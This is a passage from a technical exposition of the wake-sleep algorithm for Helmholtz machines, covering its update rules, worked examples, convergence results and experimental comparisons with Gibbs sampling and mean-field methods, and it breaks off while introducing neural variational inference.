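In what follows, unit j is in the layer above unit i. The generative weight from j down to i is wᵢⱼ, and the recognition weight from i up to j is rᵢⱼ.

Wake phase:

1. Set the pixels to a training image.
2. Work upwards with the recognition weights, turning each hidden unit j on with probability qⱼ.
3. Hold all these states fixed. For every unit i, including the pixels, calculate pᵢ, the probability of being on that the generative weights give it from the states in the layer above.
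4. Change each generative weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε sⱼ (sᵢ − pᵢ).

Sleep phase:

5. Ignore the data. Draw states for the top layer from the generative biases, then work downwards to the pixels. Hinton and colleagues call the result a "fantasy".
6. Hold these states fixed. For every hidden unit j, calculate qⱼ, the probability that the recognition weights give it from the states in the layer below.
7. Change each recognition weight by Δrᵢⱼ = ε sᵢ (sⱼ − qⱼ), then return to step 1 with another image.

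The learning rate ε is a small positive number. Biases follow the same rules, with the sending unit's state replaced by 1. Both rules are forms of the delta rule, which changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's state times the receiving unit's error. The wake rule is Neal's learning rule, except that the hidden states come from a single recognition pass instead of a long Gibbs simulation.

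Each change depends only on the two units that the weight connects, so no error signal has to travel through the network. A Boltzmann machine changes a single set of weights by subtracting the results of one of its two simulations from those of the other, and Dayan and Hinton point out that the noise in the two estimates then swamps their small difference. In wake-sleep, each phase changes its own weights and there is no subtraction. (The name "wake-sleep" now also covers methods such as DreamCoder, which, as Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, describes, search for programs in one phase and add their recurring parts to a library in the other; they share the alternation but not the Helmholtz machine.)

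### One update by hand

This example uses the earlier network with one hidden unit and two pixels. The hidden unit has a generative bias of 0 and a weight of 1.099 (the natural logarithm of 3) to each pixel. The pixels have biases of −1.099 and 0, so, as before, their probabilities of being on are 0.5 and 0.75 when the hidden unit is on, and 0.25 and 0.5 when it is off. The recognition weights and bias all start at 0, and ε is 0.1.

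The training image has pixel 1 on and pixel 2 off. The recognition weights are zero, so the hidden unit turns on with probability 0.5. If it does, the generative weights predict 0.5 for pixel 1, which is too low, and 0.75 for pixel 2, which is too high. In the sleep phase, suppose the hidden unit turns on again and produces a fantasy with pixel 1 off and pixel 2 on. The recognition network gives the hidden unit a probability of 0.5, although it was on.

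| Phase | Parameter | Old value | Sending state | State − prediction | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Hidden unit's generative bias | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Wake | Bias of pixel 1 | −1.099 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 | −1.049 |
| Wake | Bias of pixel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.75 | −0.075 |
| Wake | Weight to pixel 1 | 1.099 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 | 1.149 |
| Wake | Weight to pixel 2 | 1.099 | 1 | 0 − 0.75 | 1.024 |
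| Sleep | Hidden unit's recognition bias | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sleep | Recognition weight from pixel 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 | 0 |
| Sleep | Recognition weight from pixel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 | 0.05 |

The wake update raises the joint probability of this image and this hidden state from 0.0625 to 0.075. If the hidden unit had been off, only the biases would have changed. After the sleep update, the recognition network gives the hidden unit a 0.525 probability of being on for the same fantasy.

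If the generative weights stayed at their starting values and the sleep phase continued, the recognition weights would both approach 1.099 and the recognition bias −1.099. The hidden unit would then turn on with probability 0.75 when both pixels are on, 0.5 when one is on and 0.25 when neither is. These are the exact posterior probabilities. The recognition network can match them because the layer has no other hidden unit that could also explain the pixels.

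### The cost of a description

Hinton and colleagues presented the algorithm as a way of finding short descriptions, using the same kind of code as before, which sends the hidden states first and then the pixels. When there are several hidden layers, the sender starts at the top, and the states already sent determine the code for the next layer down. The length of the whole description is the sum of the code lengths for all the units' states. In an example from Frey and colleagues, the layers stand for objects, edges and pixels. An edge takes very few bits to send if the objects already sent make it likely, and many bits only if they make it unlikely.

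The wake rule reduces this cost directly. In the worked example, the description with the hidden unit on takes 4 bits before the update and 3.73 bits after it.

Training the recognition network to always pick the shortest description would lose the saving from random choice, which made two 4-bit descriptions as good as one 3-bit description in the earlier example. Random choice also saves bits when the descriptions differ in length. With the original weights, an image with both pixels on takes 2.42 bits if the hidden unit is on and 4 bits if it is off. Always using the shorter description therefore takes 2.42 bits. Using it three-quarters of the time raises the average length to 2.81 bits, but the random choice carries 0.81 bits of other information, so the net length is 2 bits, the shortest possible for an image of probability 1/4. Three-quarters is the posterior probability that the hidden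 unit is on, and the sleep phase approximates such probabilities with little computation.

The account leaves out the cost of sending the weights themselves. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that a full description length would include it.

### What each phase minimises

With the recognition network held fixed, the wake phase changes each generative weight, on average, in exact proportion to the downhill gradient of the free energy F, averaged over real images. F is the negative log probability of an image plus KL(Q(h | v) ‖ P(h | v)), so changes to the generative weights can lower it either by fitting the data better or by moving the model's posterior P(h | v) closer to the recognition distribution Q(h | v).

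For the small network, Frey and colleagues give a data set of 16 images that the original generative weights fit perfectly: four images with both pixels on, six with only pixel 2 on, two with only pixel 1 on and four blank. The best possible code takes 1.906 bits per image. While the recognition weights are all zero, however, F is 2.009 bits, and the average wake update moves both generative weights towards zero. If those weights reached zero and each pixel were coded separately at its average rate, F would be 1.909 bits. The hidden unit would then have no effect on the image, and an untrained recognition network would give exactly the right probabilities for that unit. With a perfect recognition network, by contrast, the average wake update to the original weights would be zero.

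The sleep phase minimises a different quantity. It maximises the average of log Q(h | v) over pairs of causes and images drawn from the generative model. Apart from a term that the recognition weights do not affect, this is the same as minimising

KL(P(h | v) ‖ Q(h | v))

averaged over fantasies. Two things have changed from the divergence in F: the distributions have swapped places, and the images come from the model instead of the world.

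The swap matters when Q cannot match the posterior. Two factorial recognition distributions over the earthquake and the truck, given that the house has jumped, illustrate this. One turns each cause on independently with probability 0.5, and the other always chooses "earthquake only".

| Recognition distribution | KL(Q‖P), nats | KL(P‖Q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Each cause on with probability 0.5 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
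| Always "earthquake only" | 0.69 | infinite |

The divergence in F heavily penalises Q for giving probability to explanations that the posterior rules out, such as both causes at once. The sleep phase instead penalises Q for giving too little probability to explanations that the posterior allows, so it moves the recognition network towards the distribution in the upper row. If the network had been giving almost all its probability to "earthquake only", the sleep phase would raise the free energy of this image by more than 3 nats while lowering its own objective.

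When Q is close to the posterior, the KL divergence is nearly the same in both directions. For a single unit, both divergences are about 0.020 nats between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, but they are 1.61 and 0.64 nats between 0.5 and 0.99. This fits the extensive simulations of Frey and colleagues, who report that following the sleep gradient almost always lowers the free energy too, as long as the weights stay small, so that few probabilities are near 0 or 1.

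A separate problem is that the sleep phase trains the recognition network on fantasies, which can differ from the data. At the start of learning, when all the weights are zero, each pixel in a fantasy is on or off with equal probability, so the recognition network is trained on noise. Later the fantasies come to resemble the data, but the recognition network still gets little training on real images to which the model assigns low probability. For example, the earthquake network generates a jump in only about one fantasy in 22,000, and this rate would be the same during sleep even if houses jumped more often in the data.

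The other option, estimating the gradient of F for the recognition weights from samples, is noisy. Várady, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, note that the variance of one such method, REINFORCE, grows linearly with the number of parameters. The sleep phase avoids this noise because every hidden unit in a fantasy has a known target. According to *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025), minimising the divergence in the direction used by the sleep phase generally gives approximations that are too spread out, which is preferable to ones that are too narrow, and several current methods of amortized inference use the same objective.

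### Does it converge?

Wake-sleep resembles the EM algorithm only in its wake phase, which takes a small step in the direction of EM's second step. Both steps of EM lower the same free energy, so EM cannot cycle between better and worse values. The sleep phase of wake-sleep lowers a different quantity, so progress in one phase can undo progress in the other. *Two related subjects of the EM algorithm* (Ikeda, 1999) reports that, because of the resemblance to EM, researchers had believed wake-sleep converged.

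The best-understood case is factor analysis, which Neal and Dayan (1997), in *Factor Analysis Using Delta-Rule Wake-Sleep Learning*, treated as a linear Helmholtz machine. With one hidden factor y, each observed variable xᵢ is gᵢy plus Gaussian noise of its own, where gᵢ is the generative weight. The recognition model estimates y as a weighted sum of the observed variables, Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, with some remaining variance s². Both sets of weights follow delta rules:

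- Wake: Δgᵢ = ε (xᵢ − gᵢy) y
- Sleep: Δrᵢ = ε (y − Σₖ rₖxₖ) xᵢ

Neal and Dayan argued that such simple rules made factor analysis a plausible alternative to Hebbian learning as a model of how the cortex changes with experience. In Hebbian learning, connections strengthen between units that are active together. Neal and Dayan had no proof that their procedure converges.

Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara (1998), in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, proved convergence for a single factor. Such proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until learning stops, but they could not find one. They instead took the average updates, treated learning as continuous in time, and tracked the divergence between the joint distributions of the recognition and generative models. Changes in the recognition variance s² sometimes increase this divergence, but changes in the generative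 weights, the noise variances and the recognition weights never do. The recognition weights converge however s² changes, and s² must then converge too.

The proof works because the recognition model can match the posterior exactly. In factor analysis, the posterior mean of y is a weighted sum of the observed variables, and the posterior variance is the same for every observation. For example, with two observed variables, weights of 1 and noise variances of 1, the exact answer is r₁ = r₂ = 1/3 and s² = 1/3. Both divergences are zero at an exact match, so it doesn't matter which one is minimized. It also doesn't matter that the training examples are fantasies, because the same formula is correct for real data.

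Ikeda and colleagues also describe a version that "sleeps well", meaning that it runs the sleep phase until the recognition model stops changing, then takes another wake step. For factor analysis, this is a generalised form of EM and converges to the maximum-likelihood solution. If the recognition model cannot match the posterior, longer sleep does not guarantee convergence to that solution. In their counterexample, the recognition mean passes through a non-linear function that the true posterior does not follow. The two divergences then have different minima, and wake-sleep does not converge to the maximum-likelihood solution.

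A sigmoid belief network with several hidden units generally falls into this second case, because explaining away makes its posterior non-factorial. *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) warns that a factorial recognition model may both bias the generative model and prevent convergence. *Geometry of EM and related iterative algorithms* (2022) makes the contrast with EM precise. It describes the wake and sleep phases as the same kind of projection, in which the model being adjusted is always the second distribution in the divergence. EM keeps the order of the two distributions fixed and adjusts the first and second in turn.

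### Handwritten digits

Without a general guarantee, Hinton and colleagues judged the algorithm by its performance. Their main test on real data used handwritten digits from a United States Postal Service collection, reduced to black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels, with 700 training examples of each digit. They trained a separate network for each digit, with 64 pixels and hidden layers of 16, 16 and 4 units. All the weights started at 0, the learning rate was 0.01, and they trained for 500 passes through the examples.

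To classify a new image, they ran it through each network ten times to estimate its average description length, then chose the digit whose network gave the lowest estimate.

| Method | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| Ten wake-sleep networks | 4.8% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | 5.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.7% |

Nearest neighbour gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. The backpropagation network had an unfair advantage, because Hinton and colleagues used the test images to choose its number of hidden units, training time and weight decay. The wake-sleep networks still made fewer errors, even though they were trained only to model the images of each digit, not to tell digits apart. Hinton and colleagues did not report how many test images they used, so it is hard to say whether the gap of 0.8 percentage points was due to chance.

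They also measured compression. The comparison was a code that treats each pixel separately and knows only how often it is on.

| Code | Average bits per new image |
|---|---|
| Separate pixels | 59.0 |
| One network for all digits | 37.3 |
| Ten networks, one per digit | 33.8 |

Sending the 64 pixels with no model would take 64 bits, so the pixel frequencies alone save very little. The figure for the ten networks includes 3.3 bits to specify which network the sender used. The single network had hidden layers of 32, 32 and 16 units and received no digit labels, yet it needed only 3.5 bits more per image than the ten networks.

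These figures exclude the bits needed to send the weights. Including them would probably make the single network's wake-sleep code shorter than that of the ten networks. The ten networks have about 14,400 generative weights and biases in total, compared with about 3,700 in the single network. If the 7,000 training images compressed as well as the new ones, the ten networks would save about 24,500 bits on them, or 2.3 bits for each extra parameter, and sending a useful weight would normally take more than that.

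The experiment is now of historical interest as digit recognition. In 1995 it showed that a network with three hidden layers could learn a useful model of real images using only local learning rules, even though the recognition network did not account for explaining away and the sleep phase minimised the wrong divergence. It did not measure how much better the same networks would have been with accurate inference.

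## What is lost when recognition treats causes as independent

For the earthquake and the truck, the network is small enough to calculate exactly what wake-sleep loses by ignoring explaining away.

### Averaging two explanations

During sleep, an earthquake alone causes half of this network's jumps and a truck alone causes the other half. Each recognition unit learns how often its own cause was on when the house jumped, so both learn a probability of 0.5. When the house jumps in the wake phase, the two units sample their states independently, so a quarter of the samples contain both causes and another quarter contain neither. The exact posterior gives these two combinations a total probability of only 0.00009. The recorded lecture *The wake-sleep algorithm* uses this example to explain what it presents as the algorithm's most serious flaw.

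The flaw is called mode averaging, where a mode is one of several separate explanations that each have high probability. Hinton and colleagues, in their work on deep belief nets, give it as a reason wake-sleep can learn poor recognition weights. Hinton describes the result as a "vague factorial distribution" that gives substantial probability to many poor explanations.

An ideal code for a jump, which has probability e⁻¹⁰, takes 14.4 bits. The free energy exceeds this by the KL divergence calculated earlier, which is 5.7 bits when both recognition units are at 0.5 and 1 bit when the network always outputs "earthquake only". No factorial distribution makes this gap noticeably smaller than 1 bit, so independence alone accounts for 1 of the 5.7 bits. The other 4.7 arise because the sleep phase minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

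The free energy has a saddle point where both recognition probabilities are 0.5. Its gradient is zero there by symmetry, but a small difference between the two units is enough to start a descent. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce the gap to 5.5 bits, and 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 2.5. A method that followed the free energy would therefore settle on one explanation. The sleep phase instead pushes both probabilities back to 0.5, because each cause was on in half of the fantasies with a jump.

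The samples get worse as the number of competing causes grows. Suppose that ten causes could each explain an observation equally well and that the posterior allows only one at a time. Sleep training gives each cause a probability of 0.1. Independent sampling selects exactly one cause 39% of the time, none 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

The problem should be worst in the top hidden layer, where the prior is independent. In the middle layers, dependence from the layers above may cancel some of it, as in the earlier shared-parent example. The lecture suggests that the independence assumption might not be so bad in those layers "if we're lucky".

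### The effect on the generative weights

Poor recognition samples affect learning because the wake phase treats them as posterior samples. Suppose the earthquake network generated the data, its generative weights already have their true values, and the sleep phase has fully trained the recognition weights. With exact inference, the wake phase would on average leave the generative weights unchanged.

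The wake rule changes the earthquake's weight in proportion to the earthquake's state times the prediction error for the jump. The table shows what happens when the house has jumped.

| Recognition sample | Probability | Prediction error | Change in earthquake's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Earthquake only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truck only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both causes | 0.25 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
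| Average | | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Samples from the exact posterior would give an average change of 0.25, because the earthquake would be the only active cause in half of the jumps. Mode averaging halves this change, because the truck is also on in half of the samples that contain an earthquake, and with both causes on, the model predicts the jump with almost no error.

Observations without a jump push the weight down. The recognition network is almost exactly right for these observations. It turns the earthquake on with a probability of about 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, since half of all earthquakes do not make the house jump. When the earthquake is on, the generative model predicts a jump with probability 0.5, so the error is −0.5, and these observations contribute −0.25 × e⁻¹⁰ on average. Jumps make up a fraction e⁻¹⁰ of the data and contribute +0.125 × e⁻¹⁰. The net change is −0.125 × e⁻¹⁰ for both the earthquake's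 weight and the truck's. With exact inference, jumps would contribute +0.25 × e⁻¹⁰, and the two contributions would cancel.

The true network is therefore not a fixed point of wake-sleep. When started at the true parameters, the algorithm weakens the weights from both causes and, to this order of approximation, leaves all three biases unchanged.

This is a worked calculation for a network of three units, not an experimental result. It shows the direction of the error better than its usual size. Jumps are so rare that a gap of 5.7 bits per jump adds only 0.00026 bits to the average description length of an observation, and the weights drift correspondingly slowly. The effect would be larger in data where many images have two competing explanations.

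A recognition network that always chose "earthquake only" would also move the generative model away from the true network, despite its smaller gap. It would attribute every jump to the earthquake, so the earthquake's weight would change by +0.25 × e⁻¹⁰ on average and the truck's by −0.25 × e⁻¹⁰. Their biases would also move apart. The generative model would drift towards a single cause that represents both events.

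### Pressure towards factorial posteriors

In 1995 Hinton and colleagues called the factorial restriction "a potentially very serious limitation" but gave a reason why it need not be fatal. The free energy includes the gap between the recognition distribution and the true posterior. If two generative models fit the data equally well, the wake phase therefore favours the one whose posterior is closer to what the recognition network can produce. As a result, learning tends to produce models in which explaining away has little effect. The lecture makes the same point, saying that "the learning comes to your rescue" where one would expect a disaster from using the wrong posterior.

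The drift in the earthquake network is an example of this effect. At the true parameters, the average log probability of the data has zero gradient with respect to the weights, so the average wake update comes entirely from the divergence. Lowering both weights makes a jump less probable when only one cause is on, so the posterior gives relatively more probability to "both" and "neither", which make up half of the recognition samples.

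Other networks give a jump the same probability but have no gap. The next table assumes that the sleep phase has finished training each network's recognition weights.

| Network | Ideal code for a jump, bits | Gap, bits | Free energy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and truck, as before | 14.4 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| Earthquake twice as common, truck's weight 0 | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Both weights 0, jump's bias −10 | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |

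In the second network, the posterior given a jump practically always has the earthquake on, and the truck keeps its prior probability. In the third, a jump doesn't change the probability of either cause. Both posteriors are factorial, so a factorial recognition network can represent them exactly. Both networks also predict the frequency of jumps as well as the original does, but the second leaves out the truck as a real cause of jumps, and the third leaves out both real causes.

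Hinton and colleagues are right about the bound, but their argument gives less reason to trust the features. A model's posterior can be factorial because the data identify each cause clearly, or because the model has merged rival causes or stopped using them.

The example is extreme in one respect, because a single binary observation cannot reveal how many causes produced it. If trucks also left tyre marks and earthquakes also cracked the road, the network would model the data better by keeping both causes. For most jumps, the marks or cracks would identify the cause, and a factorial distribution would then be nearly correct. The pressure to drop a useful distinction should therefore be strongest when other evidence rarely identifies the cause.

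Even then, the gap is only part of what the wake phase minimises. If the best model of the data has a strongly non-factorial posterior, learning can settle on a model with a somewhat worse fit and a smaller gap, or keep the better fit and the larger gap. We cannot tell from the theory alone which happens in a large network.

### Bars in a 4 × 4 image

Hinton and colleagues tested their argument on artificial 4 × 4 pixel images with known causes. The process that generated each image first chose a horizontal or vertical orientation, then decided separately whether to include each of the four bars in that orientation. The network had 16 pixel units, 8 units in the first hidden layer and 1 in the second, so each bar could have its own unit, with one left for the orientation. It trained on 2 million randomly generated images.

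After training, the fantasies had almost exactly the right distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.10 bits between the generative model and the data. The average gap between the recognition distribution and the posterior was 0.08 bits. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the gap term in the free energy had forced the network into a solution with an almost perfectly factorial posterior.

The small gap shows that the posterior is nearly factorial, but not that the pressure caused this. Bars of different orientations never occur together in these images, so nearly every image has only one possible set of bars under the process that generated the data, and its posterior is already factorial. The all-white image is an exception, because four horizontal bars produce the same pixels as four vertical bars. (A blank image leaves the orientation uncertain, but not the bars.) Hinton and colleagues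 left the ambiguous all-white images out of their published sample. A network that finds the natural description therefore has almost no explaining away to deal with by the end of training, as in the shifter task.

They also had to help the network find that description. They constrained the weights from the first hidden layer to the pixels to be positive, "to encourage an easily interpretable solution", and started the biases of the bar units at −3, which made each bar rare. When the weights could become negative, wake-sleep still found the correct distribution, but it represented the images in a much more complicated way and needed more units in the second hidden layer. Pressure towards factorial posteriors was evidently not enough to make the network use one unit per bar. The sign constraint was responsible for much of that result, and it would probably have helped a network with exact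 inference too, since it rules out causes that cancel each other's errors.

### Wake-sleep and Gibbs sampling on the same data

Training the same kind of generative model with and without the factorial assumption measures the loss more directly. Frey, Hinton and Dayan did this in *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* They generated several artificial data sets of images with 100 binary pixels each, and used 10,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 80,000 for testing.

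Besides wake-sleep, they trained sigmoid belief networks with Gibbs sampling and with the mean field method of Saul and colleagues. The mean field method also uses a factorial distribution, but it fits a separate one to each image instead of using a recognition network. For comparison, they included a simpler mixture model, in which a single cause explains each image. The table gives the average description length of a test image in bits for three of the data sets. The entropy is approximately the lowest average that any method could achieve.

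| Source of the data | Entropy | Wake-sleep | Mean field | Gibbs sampling | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network with 20 causes | 63.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 |
| Belief network with four hidden layers | unknown | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| Mixture of 20 causes, one at a time | 36.5 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 36.7 |

The first row is the fairest test of what is lost by assuming independence, because the data come from a sigmoid belief network in which several causes are active together. Wake-sleep needs 1.3 bits more per image than Gibbs sampling. A code that treats each pixel separately takes 80.7 bits, and the most that any model could save is about 17.2 bits. Wake-sleep achieves 90% of this saving and Gibbs sampling 98%, but Gibbs sampling took 240 hours to train, compared with 3 hours for wake-sleep.

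Frey and colleagues chose a different architecture for each method based on its results on the validation images, but the difference is just as large when the architecture is the same. With one layer of 20 hidden units, as in the network that produced the data, Gibbs sampling scored 63.9 bits on the validation images, mean field 64.6 and wake-sleep 65.2, where lower is better. Roughly half of the gap between wake-sleep and Gibbs sampling therefore appears even with mean field, which gives each image its own factorial distribution. The rest might come from the recognition network and its sleep training. This division is tentative because each figure comes from one training run and mean field makes another approximation besides independence.

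The 1.3-bit difference also combines two kinds of loss. The wake-sleep cost is the free energy, so some of the difference may come from poor inference on the test images rather than worse generative weights. The Gibbs cost is an upper bound too. Frey and colleagues obtained it by running the sampler for a limited time and summing the probabilities of the hidden states it visited and of those that differed from a visited state in one unit.

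The competition between causes was also not especially severe. The network that generated the data had biases of 0 and weights drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. Because the weights had random signs, the couplings between two causes partly cancel when summed over 100 pixels. Data with rare causes that all turn on the same pixels could have produced a larger loss.

### Data with one cause at a time

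In the last row of the table, exactly one of 20 causes generates each image. Wake-sleep does badly there, at 42.7 bits, while the mixture model comes within 0.2 bits of the entropy. Wake-sleep's independent recognition units cannot represent "exactly one of these", but Gibbs sampling does not assume independence and does even worse, at 44.1 bits. This suggests that explaining away may not be the main reason for wake-sleep's poor result.

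In validation, with a single layer of 20 hidden units, wake-sleep needed 50.0 bits per image, mean field 49.5 and Gibbs sampling 50.6. All three are about 13 bits above the entropy. A network of this size can do far better by using one hidden unit for each cause in the mixture and giving each unit a low prior probability of being on. If the causes were equally common, this probability would be 1/20, and exactly one unit would be on 38% of the time. The other 62% of the prior probability would be wasted, which adds only 1.4 bits per image. With suitable biases, the waste never adds more than 1.45 bits, however unequal the frequencies. The total would be about 38 bits.

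None of the three methods found this solution. Under it, the posterior is nearly factorial wherever the pixels clearly identify the responsible cause, so the factorial assumption would do little harm once a network had reached the solution. The difficulty seems to be reaching it from the starting weights, and this affected training both with and without independent recognition. Frey and colleagues report that wake-sleep could not learn that only one cause should be active at a time, and note that building groups of mutually exclusive units into the network can avoid the problem.

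Gibbs sampling also only approximates exact inference. For each training image, the sampler started at a high temperature and made 20 passes through the hidden units as it cooled, and the generative weights then learned from the resulting state. Twenty passes were apparently too few for larger networks. On the data from the 20-cause belief network, increasing the hidden layer from 20 to 50 units raised the validation code length from 63.9 to 80.4 bits with Gibbs sampling, but only from 65.2 to 65.5 bits with wake-sleep. On two further data sets, generated by networks with symmetric connections, the code lengths were 6.7 and 1.7 bits longer with Gibbs sampling than with wake-sleep. Although Gibbs sampling is accurate given enough time, stopping it too early can therefore do more harm than wake-sleep's known bias.

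The comparison also included handwritten digits, for which Gibbs sampling was too slow to run. Wake-sleep needed 39.1 bits to encode each image and mean field needed 39.5. A mixture model needed 37.5, and a belief network with no hidden units, which predicts each pixel directly from others, needed 35.9. On images that each contained two unrelated digits side by side, wake-sleep needed 80.4 bits, only slightly more than twice its figure for one digit, whereas the mixture model needed 92.7. Wake-sleep's hidden causes evidently divided the two halves of the image between them, which a mixture model cannot do. But the network without hidden units was again better than both, at 72.9 bits.

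### Good compression with mixed features

All these figures measure how well a network models the data. Frey and colleagues did not report what the hidden units had learned, so the result of 65.2 bits does not show whether each unit represented one of the 20 original causes, a blend of several or something else.

In their 1997 account of wake-sleep, Frey and colleagues report both the description length and the features from an experiment on bars. They used images of 16 × 16 pixels, again with only horizontal or only vertical bars. Each of the 16 bars in the chosen orientation appeared with probability 0.25, and noise then turned on a quarter of the pixels that were still off. The network had 36 units in its middle layer and 4 in its top layer. Generating an image takes about 170 random bits (1 for the orientation, 13 for the bars and 156 for the noise), so the lowest achievable description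 length is about 170 bits.

In the successful run, Frey and colleagues kept the weights to the pixels positive, started the biases of the middle units at −4, and at first used a much lower learning rate for connections not attached to the pixels. After 1 million training steps, 32 of the 36 middle units each represented a different bar, and the other 4 were almost always off. One of the top units controlled the bars' orientation. The description length had fallen to the optimum of 170 bits.

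In the other run, all weights and biases started at zero, the weights to the pixels could be negative, and every connection had the same learning rate. After 5 million steps, the network had still not separated the horizontal bars from the vertical ones, and the cost was 190 bits. Some middle units had learned to remove bars that other units might have added.

Coding each pixel separately would take about 253 bits. The second network took 190, so it achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible saving without finding the bars. This failure is visible in the features, but a likelihood score alone could easily have hidden it.

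This is a measured case of mixed features under wake-sleep, but it does not show that factorial recognition caused the mixing, because both runs used factorial recognition and they differed in three other respects. Nobody in these experiments trained the second network with accurate inference to see whether its units would then separate the bars. The earlier test on 6 × 6 bars, in which Gibbs sampling gave the less clear features, came closer to such a control but used rectified units. The claim that ignoring explaining away blurs the features in a sigmoid belief network therefore still depends on calculations like the earthquake and truck example, and on likelihood differences on the order of a bit.

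The successful network gives clearer evidence of a loss in recognition itself. Frey and colleagues used it to remove noise from 48 training images. It usually identified the right bars but occasionally missed one. In two cases, it also reported a bar at right angles to the others, a combination the generative process never produces. The noisy pixels gave considerable support to these false bars, leaving aside the rule that all bars in an image share an orientation. The generative model had learned this rule, but a recognition unit in the middle layer receives only the pixels, so it cannot use the rule to reject a bar that they happen to support. Further training made such errors less frequent.

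## Methods that repair or avoid the loss

Some methods keep the recognition units independent and find better probabilities for them. When the house jumps, these methods can recover at most 4.7 of the 5.7 bits that wake-sleep loses, because independence alone accounts for 1 bit of the loss. Other methods let the units depend on one another, or correct the samples after drawing them. In principle, these can recover the whole loss, and so can long Gibbs simulations and complementary priors.

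### Fitting the probabilities to each image

For each image, the mean field method of Saul and colleagues searches for the factorial distribution with the lowest free energy, without using a recognition network. Each hidden unit i has its own probability μᵢ of being on, and the search adjusts each probability based on the others.

The difficulty is the term that couples the causes, log(1 + eˣ), because its average over independent units has no simple formula. The deterministic Helmholtz machine put mean activities into the sigmoid instead, which could break the bound on the log probability. Saul and colleagues kept the bound by using a second inequality, which holds for any number ξ:

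⟨log(1 + eˣ)⟩ ≤ ξ⟨x⟩ + log⟨e^(−ξx) + e^((1−ξ)x)⟩

The brackets denote averages over the states of the units. The right-hand side is easy to compute because the average of an exponential of a sum of independent terms is a product of separate averages. If x has a standard normal distribution, the true average is 0.806, and the inequality gives 0.818 with the best ξ and 0.974 with ξ = 0. In the two-pixel example where the deterministic machine's bound failed, ξ = 0.5 gives exactly the true free energy of 4.04 nats.

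The algorithm alternates between two steps until the bound stops improving:

1. With the probabilities fixed, find the best ξ between 0 and 1 for each unit.
2. With every ξ fixed, update the probabilities of the hidden units by

μᵢ = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ μⱼ + Σ_c [w_cᵢ (μ_c − ξ_c) + K_cᵢ])

The sum over j covers the unit's parents and the sum over c covers its children. If a child is a pixel, μ_c is its observed value. Rival causes affect one another through K_cᵢ, which depends on the current probabilities of the child's other parents.

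With only the earthquake and the truck as causes, one can calculate the averages exactly, without ξ. When the house has jumped, the earthquake's log odds are 9.31 if the truck is off and −9.31 if it is on. The mean field update averages these two values using the truck's current probability. If that probability is 0.4, the earthquake's log odds become 1.86, a probability of 0.87. The truck's log odds then become −6.80, a probability of 0.001, and the next update raises the earthquake's probability to 0.9999.

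In mean field, a cause that is slightly more probable lowers the other's probability, which raises its own further. Mean field therefore settles on one explanation, whereas sleep training gives each cause a probability of 0.5, its overall frequency among jumps.

The causes separate like this only if they compete strongly enough. For two evenly matched causes with a coupling of J, a small departure from 0.5 in one probability produces a departure |J|/4 times as large in the other. The imbalance grows if the coupling is stronger than 4 nats and shrinks if it is weaker, until both probabilities return to 0.5. But the loss from assuming independence is small in the weaker case. It is 0.15 bits at the earlier coupling of −1.88, and only 0.63 bits even at −4.

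A search that chooses one explanation per image will choose the earthquake for about half the jumps and the truck for the rest if it starts from random probabilities. On average, the generative weights then change almost exactly as they would with posterior samples, although the free energy of every jump is still 1 bit too high. If the search always starts from the same slightly unequal probabilities, it chooses the same cause for every jump.

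### How well mean field works

Saul and colleagues first checked the bound on 10,000 random networks with layers of 2, 4 and 6 units, small enough for exact calculation. The bound on the log probability that all six bottom units were off was wrong by 1.6% on average. Assuming that all patterns were equally likely gave a root-mean-square error of 22.6%. However, the weights lay between −1 and 1, so one child could couple two parents by at most 0.24 nats, and six children could couple them by at most 1.44 nats. The test therefore provides little evidence about strong competition. Saul and colleagues also warn that the method must fail for some networks, because it cannot represent logical constraints or strong correlations.

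They also trained one network for each digit on the postal images used to test wake-sleep. Each network had hidden layers of 24 and 8 units and made five passes through 700 training images. The networks misclassified 184 of 4,000 test images, or 4.6%. Wake-sleep misclassified 4.8%, or about 192 images, on the same division of the data, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wake-sleep achieved a slightly shorter description length than mean field. The mean field score works out to 32.7 bits per image, compared with 30.5 for the ten wake-sleep networks after subtracting the bits used to name the digit. The comparison is rough because the architectures and training times differed and the second inequality makes the mean field figure a little too high. On the 20-cause data described earlier, mean field's result was about halfway between those of wake-sleep and Gibbs sampling.

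This method needs a new iterative calculation for every image, both in training and afterwards. But the observed units can be anywhere in the network, which helps with missing data, and the network need not have layers. Training still favours networks with factorial posteriors. Saul and colleagues consider improving the bound this way less desirable than improving the fit, but they also see it as a form of regularisation that favours simple solutions.

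### Training the recognition network on the free energy

Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, kept the recognition network and its single pass but changed the signal that trains it. Their method draws hidden states from the recognition network for a real image, then changes each recognition weight in proportion to

[log P(h, v) − log Q(h | v) − B(v)] × sᵢ (sⱼ − qⱼ)

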